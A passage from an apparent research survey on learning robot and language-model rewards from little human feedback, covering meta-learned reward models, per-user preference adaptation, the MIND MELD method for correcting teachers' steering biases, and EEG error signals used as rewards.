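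With the expert's answers, the few-shot method learned to close the window, but PEBBLE did not. The few-shot method's advantage was less clear on the door task, where PEBBLE made real progress, probably because a robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it. The pre-trained reward model favoured grasping the handle first, and Hejna and Sadigh cite this task as a case where pre-training constrained the model too much.

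All four people taught the simple arm to reach a goal, giving 48 answers for each policy, and all four got a better result from the few-shot method. Performance began to fall when fewer than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the task's true reward, although four people are too few to locate that threshold precisely. The tests show that a few dozen answers are enough for a person to convey a goal the researchers had set, which is easier than conveying a wish the person has never had to put into words.

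People had trouble answering questions that were selected because the reward models disagreed about them. The two clips in such a question may differ only by a slight change in a joint and look identical to a person. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip questions, and they chose half of the window and door questions at random. Pre-training also helped, because a robot that soon starts to move objects produces clips that are easy to tell apart. Near the end of the window task, the few-shot agent's question showed one closed window and one open one, while PEBBLE's showed two similar arm positions. On the window and door tasks, the expert skipped fewer of the few-shot agent's questions and answered more of them correctly. A teacher's accuracy thus depends partly on the learner, and a simulated teacher with a fixed error rate cannot capture this effect.

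### Goals outside the earlier tasks

Pre-training can also slow learning. Suppose the window's handle has wet paint, and the new goal is to stay away from it. The toy model starts with a weight of 2 on being near the handle. A person prefers a clip in which the gripper stays away to one in which it touches the handle, and the model gives that choice a probability of only 0.12. With the same step size as before, the model needs six updates on this answer to favour the right clip, while a model that starts with a weight of 0 needs one.

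Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better when a new task lies far outside the range of the old ones, but they did not test such a case. In their simpler tests, the new goal always fell within the range of the old ones. For example, a simulated cheetah learned to run at 1.5 metres per second from about 100 simulated comparisons, after pre-training on ten speeds between 0.25 and 2.75. The Meta-World tasks differ more from one another, but they share a robot arm and many of its movements. The twentyfold saving therefore applies to new tasks that closely resemble old ones.

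A reward model can also adapt too freely. According to *FLoRA* (2025), adapting a pre-trained reward model to a small set of new preferences can make it forget so much that the robot no longer performs its original task. *FLoRA* keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Hejna and Sadigh's resets preserve the starting weights, but the adapted copy can still forget.

*PrefO2O* (2026) relies on old tasks even more heavily. It learns patterns that recur in the preferences from several tasks, then uses them to generate comparisons for a new task, with some allowance for unfamiliar data. It collects no human feedback on the new task, so a user who wants something unusual cannot express that preference.

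### Choosing among known tasks

*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adapts the policy instead of the reward model. Its system, ANOLE, trains one policy on many tasks at once. The policy receives five extra numbers that identify the current task, and changing them changes its behaviour without further training. On a new task, the agent works out these numbers from a person's comparisons alone, without access to the new task's reward. It does need the rewards of the earlier tasks during training.

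ANOLE first draws a pool of candidate settings from the range the old tasks covered. For each candidate, a learned model predicts which clip someone with that goal would prefer. The person then answers ten comparisons, and ANOLE adopts the candidate with the fewest wrong predictions.

This resembles the Rényi–Ulam game, a version of twenty questions in which the person answering sometimes lies. With honest answers, ten yes-or-no questions can single out one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates. If up to two answers may be wrong, there are 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 possible patterns of error for each candidate, so ten answers can distinguish only about 1,024 / 56, or 18, candidates, which is the size of ANOLE's pool.

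Simple elimination would discard a candidate after one wrong prediction, so a single mistake by the person could remove the right one. ANOLE gives each candidate a weight instead, equal to the number of error patterns still open to it:

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{2-m}\binom{10-k}{\ell}$$

Here k is the number of answers so far and m is the number that the candidate failed to predict. Every candidate starts with a weight of 56. After one answer, a candidate's weight is 46 if it predicted the answer correctly and 10 if it did not. ANOLE looks for the question whose less helpful answer would leave the smallest total weight.

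The main tests used simulated robots and simulated answers, a fifth of them wrong on average. ANOLE beat elimination, random questions and two versions of an earlier meta-learning method. When every answer was correct, elimination did just as well. In a smaller test with human answers, a participant compared movements drawn on a flat map that also showed the target direction. Each of three tasks had 20 runs of ten questions, and 6.2% of the answers were wrong. ANOLE scored better than it had with the noisier simulated answers. Ren and colleagues report no results for other methods with human answers, so the evidence that ANOLE outperforms them comes only from simulation.

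Ten answers are far fewer than Hejna and Sadigh needed, and ANOLE does not have to train a new policy afterwards. But its tasks were simpler, mostly choosing a direction or speed of movement, and none of these studies compares the two methods directly. ANOLE also handles unfamiliar goals worse. It only considers candidates within the range of the old tasks, so for a goal outside that range it picks the best-fitting known task, however many questions the person answers. Hejna and Sadigh's reward model can at least move away from its starting point.

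### Asking better questions

Another approach needs no old tasks and is meant to save the person's time by choosing each question more carefully. Hejna and Sadigh argue that this gains little over random questions in practice. In their own experiments, choosing questions by disagreement clearly helped on the drawer task but made no difference on some others, similar to what Christiano and colleagues had found.

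Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, measure a reward model's uncertainty differently, using the curvature of its loss. If changing a weight barely affects the loss, the answers so far provide little information about that weight. Their program uses this estimate to pick a response that could well be the best, then pairs it with a second response. The second can be another strong response, one whose chance of winning the comparison is especially uncertain, or one that balances these two criteria.

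They tested this on a small language model, with another model answering in place of people. After 1,400 comparisons, the best version of their reward model correctly predicted 59.7% of new comparisons, against 56.1% for a model trained on random pairs and 50% for guessing. After 3,500 comparisons, in a single run, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. The best setting in that run selected only strong rivals, while the setting that selected only for uncertainty reached 58.7%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing good answers with each other.

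An agent can also ask fewer questions by asking only at certain moments. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and J H (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. The arm asked for the right action when its progress stalled or reversed, waited a while after each request, and stopped asking when its budget ran out. A program supplied the feedback, which was a correction rather than a comparison. The arm learned to succeed every time with 0.66 requests per successful grasp, half as many as an arm that always asked. But an arm that asked at random moments also succeeded every time, with 0.63 requests per successful grasp. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task. The result supports asking less often, but it doesn't show that their rule for when to ask is better than asking at random.

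A method can use data from related tasks and also choose its questions carefully, as Hejna and Sadigh's does. In these studies, data from related tasks reduced the amount of feedback needed far more than careful questions did. Where no such data exist, asking better questions may be the only way to need less feedback.

### Treating each user as a task

For a language-model assistant, the useful earlier experience may be other users rather than other tasks. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO* (Few-Shot Preference Optimization), treat each user as a task. The model reads a few of the user's past comparisons in its prompt, along with a new question, and tries to write the answer that this user would prefer. The training objective averages over users u:

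$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\,L_\theta\big(\text{new comparison by }u\;\big|\;N\text{ earlier comparisons by }u\big)\Big]$$

MAML's inner gradient step is missing. As in RL², the inner loop runs in memory, and the outer loop trains the weights so that reading the comparisons is enough. In the version with the best results, the loss on a new comparison is

$$L_\theta=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

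Here π_θ(y) is the probability the model gives to an answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability given by a frozen copy from before this training, and the subscripts w and l mark the preferred and rejected answers. Training widens the gap between the two answers, compared with the frozen copy, until it reaches the target set by β.

After training, the model's weights are fixed, so all its information about a user is in the prompt. With four comparisons, it can distinguish at most 16 kinds of user, and with eight, at most 256. In a variant, the model first writes a description of the user from the comparisons and then uses that description to answer. PAHF, which came later, also stores preferences as written notes.

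Few data sets contain many comparisons from each of many people, so Singh and colleagues had language models generate over a million comparisons by invented users. Their largest test had 1,500 such users. The first user descriptions were too thin to produce consistent choices, so the same user might prefer vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. The researchers had a language model add details until each description determined the choice. This reduced the uncertainty in the answers from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss.

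In tests with invented users, an automated judge compared each method's answers with those of the original model. The trained model won 82.6% of the time, and having it first write a description of the user raised this to 90.3%. The original model won 90.9% of the time when given the user's true description, but 63.2% when shown the user's comparisons without further training, so the training across users mattered. IPO, the same kind of preference training without the few-shot format, won 72.4%, which suggests that part of the gain came from answers that most users liked better.

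Singh and colleagues also tested the model on 50 real people recruited online. Each person made some comparisons, then chose between a personalised answer and an ordinary one on 11 new questions. They preferred the personalised answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on example answers 72% of the time. This is good evidence that training on invented users can help with real ones, but weaker evidence of personalisation, because the study did not include a model that had the same preference training but did not see the user's comparisons. Giving the model a stranger's comparisons would have been a more direct check. The questions covered harmless topics such as travel. The researchers did not follow anyone over time, so the study cannot show how the model handles preference drift.

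Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, return to Hejna and Sadigh's design and apply it to users of language models. They doubt that a few comparisons in a prompt can capture a person's particular tastes when the weights are fixed. A full set of weights for each user, on the other hand, would overfit so little data. Their reward for user i is a weighted mix of K shared reward functions:

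$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The inner loop changes only the user's weights w. The outer loop improves the starting weights and the shared functions φ. It gives more importance to users whose preferences are hard to learn, because an average would favour the majority. Cai and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on existing data sets of personal preferences. The method still cannot capture the tastes of someone who does not fit any mix of the shared functions.

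### Steering the tasks that a meta-learner trains on

If a new goal lies outside the range of the old tasks, a person could also help by changing the meta-learner's training tasks. *Human-Machine Collaboration on Generative Meta-Learning* (Parakkal Unni and Kaski, 2026) describes a system in which a generator produces training tasks and an expert judges, yes or no, whether they resemble the situation the learner will face. A reinforcement-learning agent adjusts the generator's settings to get more yes answers, while the meta-learner trains on every batch.

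In one test, the learner had to recover a hidden quantity from pairs of noisy measurements. A slope determined how the measurements depended on that quantity. It started between 0.5 and 1.0 during training but lay between 1.5 and 1.7 in use. The expert said yes to slopes between 1.4 and 1.8, with 90% reliability, and gave one answer at each of the 500 training steps. Averaged over all but the first 30 steps, the error in use was 1.49, compared with 21.35 for a learner that trained only on the starting range and 10.61 for one whose expert answered at random. A much simpler program, which learned only whether to move the slope up or down, did equally well, with an error of 1.40. The more elaborate agent did better only when there were two slopes to adjust.

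Meta-learning itself did not always help. Replacing it with ordinary training raised the error from 1.49 to 4.88 in this test, but did not worsen results in another, which involved a vibrating spring.

No people took part in any of these experiments. The simulated expert saw the generator's setting directly and made random mistakes. A real expert would have to judge the setting from the data and may be consistently wrong. In principle, the generator can compensate for a consistent bias. Suppose the right setting is 5 with a variance of 1, and the expert's approval is centred on 6 with a variance of 2. By Parakkal Unni and Kaski's formula for bell-shaped distributions, a generator centred on 4 with a variance of 2 makes the accepted examples match the target exactly. But the generator could aim at 4 only if it already knew the expert's bias. The agent in the experiments moves towards whatever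 the expert approves, so with this expert it would head for 6.

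## Learning how each teacher errs: MIND MELD

A program must identify an expert's consistent bias before it can allow for it, and people who correct a robot are biased in different ways. When a simulated car heads for an obstacle, one person turns the wheel much too far, another barely turns it, and a third turns it a second too late. DAgger trains the car on all these corrections as if they were right. DAgger can do even worse than cloning when the teachers are human and the learner is a neural network, according to earlier work cited in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021).

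MIND MELD (Mutual Information-driven Meta-learning from Demonstration) measures how a teacher tends to err and adjusts the teacher's corrections to compensate. The full version appears in *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022). The method assumes that people make the same kinds of error from one task to the next, so tendencies measured on tasks with known answers also apply to tasks whose answers are unknown.

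### Measuring a teacher's habits

A new teacher begins with 16 calibration drives in a simulator, the first four for practice. In each drive, a car heads for a large orange ball among obstacles, and the teacher turns a steering wheel to show what the car should do. The drives were recordings, so the steering had no effect on the car, but participants believed that a program was driving. The car reached the ball in some recordings but not in others.

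For each moment of a recording, a planning program that knows where the obstacles are finds an efficient path from the car to the ball, and a controller calculates the steering angle that would keep the car on that path. If the teacher's angle at time t is a_t and the calculated angle is o_t, the adjustment needed is d_t = o_t − a_t.

Three neural networks learn to predict this adjustment. An encoder condenses the teacher's steering in a short window around t into a summary, z. A prediction network combines z with an embedding, w, a short list of numbers describing the teacher, and outputs the predicted adjustment d̂_t. Adding d̂_t to the teacher's angle gives the label that the car learns from. The third network estimates w from z and d̂_t.

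Two invented teachers show why w is needed. Cara turns the wheel 50% farther than she should, and Dan steers correctly but half a second late. The table shows their steering angles in degrees, at half-second intervals through one bend.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle needed | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara's angle | 0 | 15 | 45 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
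| Adjustment for Cara | 0 | −5 | −15 | −20 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan's angle | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Adjustment for Dan | 0 | +10 | +20 | +10 | −20 | −20 | 0 |

Cara's wheel is at 30 degrees in step 5 and needs to come down by 10. Dan's is at 30 degrees in step 4 and needs to go up by 10. The steering record alone does not show which correction is needed, because an accurate teacher would produce Cara's record on a sharper bend and Dan's on a bend that came half a second later. The networks receive no picture of the road, so they depend on w to tell these cases apart.

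Given Cara's w, the prediction network should reduce every angle by a third. If it is given Dan's w, it should replace each angle with the one from the next step. It can use later angles because the car trains between drives, when the whole steering record is available. Using the wrong teacher's w can be worse than making no adjustment. If the network corrected Cara's angles for lateness, her total error over the seven steps would rise from 50 degrees to 110.

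### Tying the description to the corrections

The networks train on the sum of two losses:

$$L=\lVert \hat w-w\rVert+\lambda\,\lVert \hat d-d\rVert$$

The second term is small when the predicted adjustment matches the one needed, and λ sets its weight. The first is small when the third network's estimate, ŵ, is close to the teacher's embedding. It stands in for the mutual information between the embedding and the corrections, meaning how much the corrections reveal about the embedding. That quantity is too hard to compute directly, so the method raises a lower bound on it:

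$$I(w;z,\hat d)=H(w)-H(w\mid z,\hat d)\;\ge\;H(w)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(w\mid z,\hat d)\big]$$

H(w) is the uncertainty about the teacher beforehand, and q is the probability that the third network gives to the true embedding. If Cara and Dan are equally likely, H(w) is one bit. If z and d̂ contain no information about who is steering, q is 0.5 and the bound is 0. If the network can identify the teacher from them with 90% confidence, q is 0.9 and the bound rises to 0.85 bits. The term therefore discourages the networks from ignoring w and making the same average adjustment for everyone.

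The outer loop trained the networks on the calibration drives of 76 people. For each new teacher, the inner loop freezes the networks, starts w at the average of the earlier embeddings, and changes w until the predicted adjustments fit that teacher's calibration drives. The system stores what it learns about the teacher in w, separately from the policy weights, which store what the car learns about driving.

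### Results in the driving simulator

Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay first tried MIND MELD on simulated teachers who steered too far or too little, and did so early, late or on time. It improved the teachers' labels by 61% on the calibration tasks and by 55% on new tasks. In a pilot with 34 people, the improvement was 63%.

Real teachers often turned the wheel by the wrong amount and at the wrong time. *Data-Driven Personalization Techniques to Account for Heterogeneity in Human-Machine Interaction* (Schrum, 2023) describes one who turned it 127 degrees too far on average and a second early, and another who turned it 32 degrees too little and 1.7 seconds late. A third was nearly accurate, and MIND MELD left that person's steering almost unchanged.

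For the main test, Schrum and colleagues recruited 42 new people, mostly students. After calibration, each person taught three cars, in random order, to reach the ball on a harder course. One car learned by cloning from full demonstrations, one by DAgger, and one by DAgger with labels adjusted by MIND MELD. All three started from the same demonstration, and each then had twelve trials, according to the *MIND MELD* project page.

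MIND MELD improved the new teachers' calibration labels by 37.6%, compared with 55% for the 76 people whose data had trained the networks. Its cars reached the ball 2.1 times as often as DAgger's and 2.6 times as often as cars trained by cloning. By the seventh trial, every MIND MELD car had reached the ball at least once. Neither DAgger nor cloning achieved this during the study. The average final distance from the ball was 20.4 units with MIND MELD, 24.8 with DAgger and 28.2 with cloning. MIND MELD's advantage over DAgger was larger for teachers who reacted later.

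Participants also rated the MIND MELD car higher than the DAgger car, by 1.1 points for likeability and 1.2 for intelligence on nine-point scales, and by 0.8 for trust on a five-point scale. They rated the workload 8.1 points lower out of 100, although they did the same task with both methods, turning a wheel while the car drove itself. The workload difference remained when the researchers left out the questions about performance and frustration, so teaching may feel like less work when the car learns from it.

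Schrum also tested whether the adjustments had to be personal, by retraining each participant's car with another person's embedding, chosen at random. The average distance worsened from 20.4 to 22.2 but was still better than DAgger's 24.8. More than half of the gain over DAgger may therefore come from correcting habits that most teachers share. The comparison is rough because the cars were retrained on recorded corrections, so nobody reacted to their new behaviour.

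### Telling teachers what they do wrong

The teacher cannot see MIND MELD's adjustments. Cara would see her car improve, conclude that she steers well, and keep over-steering when she taught a robot without MIND MELD. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) therefore uses the embedding to coach the teacher instead.

To make each person's embedding, w, translate into advice, the new version adds a network that predicts from w how much the person over- or under-steers and how early or late they act. Training this network arranges the embeddings so that one straight line separates over-steerers from under-steerers and another separates early teachers from late ones. The researchers also calculate the embedding of a perfect teacher, whose steering would need the least adjustment. The further a teacher is from that point in steering or timing, the stronger the spoken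 advice. For example, a teacher may be told to turn the wheel "a lot" less rather than "a bit" less.

Advice soon makes the old embedding outdated. Another network estimates the new embedding from the teacher's latest demonstrations, the earlier embeddings and the advice already given, so the teacher doesn't have to repeat the calibration drives.

Schrum reports three studies of this method. In one, 27 people repeated the calibration drives four times and heard helpful advice, deliberately bad advice or no advice about how far to turn the wheel. Those who heard helpful advice moved 0.33 units closer to the perfect teacher on that measure, and those who heard bad advice moved 0.30 units away. The group without advice hardly changed, so practice alone does not explain the improvement. But people who learned to turn the wheel by the right amount got worse at timing.

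The next study, with 39 people, therefore covered both errors. Participants who heard about both after each round improved their steering significantly more than those who heard nothing. Other participants heard only about their larger error, and their results did not differ significantly from those of either group, so the study does not settle whether it is better to mention both errors or only the larger one.

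In the last study, 60 people taught a car on three new courses, giving six demonstrations on each. Only some of the teachers received coaching. On the third course, the coached teachers' cars finished closer to the ball (p = 0.045). When everyone repeated the calibration drives at the end, the coached teachers had improved more in how far they turned the wheel, but not significantly more in timing. They also trusted the car more and reported less workload.

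The evidence that teachers changed is stronger than the evidence that their cars learned better, which rests on a narrow result on one course. None of the three studies compared coaching with MIND MELD's silent adjustments, so they don't show which teaches a car better. The two could work together, with the system correcting for the errors the teacher still makes.

### Taking the teacher at their word

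Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, also want to get more out of each correction, but they assume the teacher is right. In their method, PPL, a row of dots on the screen shows where the car would go in the next second if it kept its current action. The person takes over with a gamepad only when the car is about to fail, such as when the dots lead to a crash.

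Early interventions keep the car safe, but they also keep it out of the dangerous states where it most needs to learn. PPL fills this gap with comparisons. Suppose the car is driving straight at a parked van and the person steers 20 degrees left. PPL records that the person prefers "20 degrees left" to "straight on", and it does so for the next few states the car would have reached without the intervention. The policy π then trains on

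$$L(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid\tilde s)-\beta\log\pi(a_n\mid\tilde s)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a_h\mid s)\big]$$

Here a_h is the person's action, a_n is the car's action, s is the state in which the person took over, and s̃ is a predicted state. The function σ turns a difference into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and β sets how sharply the probability changes with that difference. The first term favours the person's action over the car's in the predicted states, and the second is ordinary behaviour cloning.

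The person never steered in those predicted states, so 20 degrees may be too little close to the van. Looking further ahead covers more of the danger but makes the borrowed action less likely to be right. Cai, Peng and Zhou prove a bound on the policy's shortfall that includes both errors. In their driving tests, looking four steps (0.4 seconds) ahead worked best.

After 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them controlled by a human expert, PPL's cars completed 76% of test drives. The expert completed 95%. The training run took 12 minutes. The best of the other methods reached 46% with 4,900 human-controlled steps, and cloning completed no drives after 20,000 steps. In a separate test with a trained network in place of the person, removing the comparisons cut PPL's success rate from 81% to 42%.

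Cai, Peng and Zhou acknowledge that real teachers can be inconsistent or wrong. PPL's comparisons tolerate some error. If the car is driving straight when it needs to steer 20 degrees, Cara will steer 30, which is still better than going straight, so the comparison is correct. Steering 60 degrees would be worse than going straight, and PPL would copy that false comparison to all four predicted states. The cloning term copies the teacher's angle in either case. The dots may help Dan more than any adjustment, since they give him up to a second's warning.

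Schrum and colleagues describe MIND MELD as complementary to methods in which the person chooses when to intervene, so it could in principle adjust PPL's corrections too. It would probably need new calibration drives, because a person who has taken control sees the car respond to the wheel and may steer differently from someone whose steering has no effect.

### The cost of calibration

MIND MELD requires 16 calibration drives, more than the 12 teaching trials each car had, so calibration makes most sense for people who will teach many tasks. The main study did not account for this extra work. Everyone did the calibration drives, but only MIND MELD used them, and DAgger might have narrowed the gap with 16 more drives on the actual course.

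Calibration also requires tasks with known answers. The answers need not be perfect. In Schrum's tests, MIND MELD still beat DAgger when the calculated angles were off by 15%. A planner can supply the answers in a simulator, but a household robot has no planner that can work out the right way to load a dishwasher. One proposal, from the project page, is to calibrate such a robot on simple tasks with a block before it moves on to housework. Schrum also proposes translating a person's embedding from one type of robot to another, but has not tested this.

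A planner's answer is also not always what the teacher intended. If someone deliberately steers far around obstacles, MIND MELD will treat this as over-steering and remove the caution along with the errors. Schrum suggests that the robot could ask people what they intended.

### Whether a style stays fixed

The original method measures a teacher's style once and treats it as permanent, although Schrum and colleagues expect it to change over longer periods. In the coaching studies, people's average error in how far they turned the wheel barely changed over four rounds without advice, but a few spoken sentences of advice shifted it in either direction. A single calibration may be enough for one session if nothing prompts the teacher to change.

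The car's own progress could be such a prompt. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people judged the same action differently depending on how the learner had behaved earlier, and corrections may shift similarly. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies whether people correct a robot differently when it is more competent or its movements are easier to read. MIND MELD's calibration drives mix successes and failures, so they measure a teacher's average style. If Cara steers more gently as her car improves, an adjustment based on that average will turn her now-accurate corrections into under-steering.

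## Error signals read from the brain

Pressing keys, comparing clips and turning a wheel all take effort, but electrodes can pick up feedback from a person who is only watching a robot. A fraction of a second after someone notices a mistake, the voltage on their scalp changes in a characteristic way, called an error-related potential. It occurs after people's own mistakes and after those of a machine they are watching, so it can serve as implicit feedback.

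### From scalp voltage to reward

Electroencephalography (EEG) records scalp voltage, usually through a cap of electrodes. To isolate the error-related potential, researchers average the responses to many mistakes and subtract the average response to correct actions. The difference typically dips at about 200 milliseconds, peaks at about 300 and dips again at about 400. The pattern varies widely, and a review by Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, found no fixed sequence of peaks for any kind of error. An agent also has to detect the potential after a single action, when other brain activity, eye blinks and electrical noise can hide it.

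Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, processed the EEG recording in a typical way. Their software marked the time of each of the agent's actions on the recording, removed frequencies outside 0.5 to 40 Hz to eliminate slow drift and mains interference, and extracted an 800-millisecond segment around each action. It then combined the electrode signals in the proportions that best separated responses to right and wrong actions. A regression model gave each segment a score, and any score above a threshold counted as an error. In the simplest version, each detected error subtracted a penalty from the agent's ordinary reward.

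The regression model learns from labelled examples, so someone has to know which actions were wrong. This is hard to know if nobody has solved the agent's task yet.

### Watching an agent play

Xu and colleagues had five people watch an agent play three simple games. In Wobble, a cursor moves left or right towards a target. In Catch, a cart has to get under a falling egg, and in Maze, the agent looks for a path to a fixed goal. The agent moved every 1.5 seconds, and each person spent less than 15 minutes on each game.

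The decoder's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen mistake above a randomly chosen correct action, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. When trained and tested on the same game, the decoder scored 0.89 for Maze, 0.83 for Catch and 0.77 for Wobble. A decoder trained on Catch, where the right move is obvious, still scored 0.81 when used unchanged on Maze, so the agent could learn the maze without anyone first labelling its moves. A decoder trained on Wobble scored only 0.69.

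If a person watched every step of the agent's training in Maze, the agent needed about 2,070 responses, or some 52 minutes of watching. To reduce this, Xu and colleagues had people watch 20 games before training began, which took about 506 responses, or 13 minutes. From the decoded labels they fitted a value Q_h for each action a in each state s, on the assumption that the person would choose actions with probability

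$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q_h(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q_h(s,a')/\alpha}}$$

where α sets how strongly the person favours the best action. Fitting raises this probability for actions without an error signal and lowers it for the others. The agent received an extra reward derived from these values, with a weight that halved about every 55 games, so wrong labels had less and less influence.

This agent learned the maze 2.25 times as fast as one rewarded only for winning. It also beat the agent that a person had watched at every step. The sample is small, and its exact size is unclear because a later table in the paper lists decoding accuracies for twelve people.

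Xu and colleagues also argue that EEG is more accurate than pressing keys. Online workers who labelled moves in a maze caught only 53% of the wrong ones at 1.5 seconds per move, and 22% at half a second. But these workers were not the people who gave EEG feedback, and the setting was different. Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (2023), in *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, compared the two kinds of feedback on the same task, with three people giving each. A simulated robot arm had to carry a block around a wall, and was scored on both success and the directness of its path. The arm scored 0.23 without human feedback, between 0.33 and 0.60 with live EEG, and between 0.62 and 0.65 with accurate key presses. However, the 0.60 came from a person whose decoder scored 0.53, barely better than guessing. Some of the gain may therefore have come from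 other parts of the training procedure, which could have been tested with a run using random feedback.

### Graded rewards for a robot arm

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (July 2025) based the robot's reward on the decoder's confidence, which a threshold would discard. If the decoder put the probability of an error at p, the robot received a reward of 1 − p, so a clearly bad move might get 0.1 and a doubtful one 0.5.

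In simulation, the arm had to pick up a can and place it at a goal without hitting a lemon, a bottle or other objects on the table. One baseline received only the task reward for success and avoiding collisions. The other also received a hand-designed reward for staying near an ideal path. The results table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Training steps | Task reward only | Task reward and EEG | Task reward and hand-designed reward |
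|---|---|---|---|
| First 50,000 | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Next 50,000 | 1% | 17% | 25% |
| Last 50,000 | 0% | 39% | 54% |

Kim and colleagues replayed EEG from a public data set of 12 people, and no one watched the simulated arm. They cite Ehrlich and Cheng's *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (2018) for the data. The people in that study had watched a small humanoid robot turn its head towards or away from a target. The July paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched these recordings to the arm's movements. If a program picked an error recording whenever the arm did something wrong, the program, rather than a person, determined whether the arm had made a mistake. If the recordings simply played in order, the reward contained no information about the arm. The result shows at most that an arm can learn from a reward with this kind of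 noise in it.

A master's thesis from December 2025, Kim's *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, reports the same experiment with the same numbers, so it adds no independent evidence. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, November 2025) is a separate study. It again used existing recordings and a simulated arm, but changed the reward to 0.5 − p, so that a doubtful move gets no reward and a clearly bad one gets a negative reward. With a weight of 0.3 on this reward, success rose to 37%, from 22% without EEG. With a weight of 0.5, it fell to 14%. In the July study, the highest weight tested, 0.7, had worked best, so the weight has to be tuned for each task.

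Robots have learned simpler things from live signals. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), seven people gestured to a simulated robot, which used their error-related potentials to learn which action each gesture called for. The decoder's accuracy, averaged over right and wrong actions, was 91%. The researchers then repeated the test with a real robot.

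### When noise changes the ranking

Suppose a decoder flags 70% of bad actions and 20% of good ones, and each flag lowers the agent's score by one point. If one action in five is bad, then 14% of all actions are bad and flagged, and 16% are good and flagged, so most flags are false alarms. The agent can still learn by averaging, because a bad action loses 0.7 points on average and a good one loses 0.2. After ten tries of each, there is about a 1% chance that the good action has at least as many flags as the bad one.

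More generally, if the decoder flags a fraction h of bad actions and f of good ones, the average penalty is

$$f+(h-f)\,b$$

where b is 1 for a bad action and 0 for a good one. As long as h is larger than f, noise makes the difference between good and bad smaller but doesn't reverse it.

This only holds if h and f are the same everywhere. Suppose a robot arm can either stop short of a cup, which is wrong, or reach quickly past a glass to get it, which is right. People hardly react to a robot that does nothing, so the decoder flags the stop 30% of the time. The quick reach startles them, so the decoder flags it 40% of the time. The arm will learn to stop, and more feedback of the same kind will reinforce that choice.

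Decoders' error rates differ between situations. In Maze, Xu and colleagues' decoder caught 77% of moves to a wrong square but 72% of the times the agent wrongly stayed put. Ehrlich and Cheng ran the same procedure with a cursor and with the robot's head. Their decoders flagged 87% of the cursor's errors and 8% of its correct moves, but 66% of the robot's errors and 29% of its correct moves. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that decoding gets harder when what people see, hear and feel doesn't match.

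None of these studies measured a reversal. The November robot study may show a mild one, because the condition that put too much weight on EEG had the fewest collisions as well as the fewest successes. Kim and colleagues suggest that the amplified noise made the robot too cautious.

### Calibrating to a new person

Ehrlich and Cheng trained a separate decoder for each of 11 people, using up to 500 trials per task. For the robot's head, decoding accuracy ranged from close to chance to above 75%. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe another experiment in which calibration took about 200 trials per person. Researchers usually stage mistakes in 20–30% of such trials, so each person would see 40 to 60 deliberate errors before the robot starts learning.

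A decoder may also fail on a new task with the same person. When Ehrlich and Cheng used the cursor decoders on the robot, the decoders caught only 35% of errors, and the researchers advise against reusing them without recalibration. Xu and colleagues' decoder lost much less performance when moved from Catch to Maze, perhaps because both are grid games on a screen.

The robot-arm studies avoided personal calibration by training each person's decoder on data from the other eleven people. In the July study, most of these decoders were 70–90% accurate, but some were only slightly better than chance. Such a pooled decoder suits people whose brain responses resemble the average.

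Meta-learning could do better by treating each person as a task, as MIND MELD did with steering. A decoder trained this way might need only a few dozen labelled responses from each new person. None of these studies used this approach, but Ehrlich and Cheng cite work in which data from earlier tasks greatly shortened calibration for a new task.

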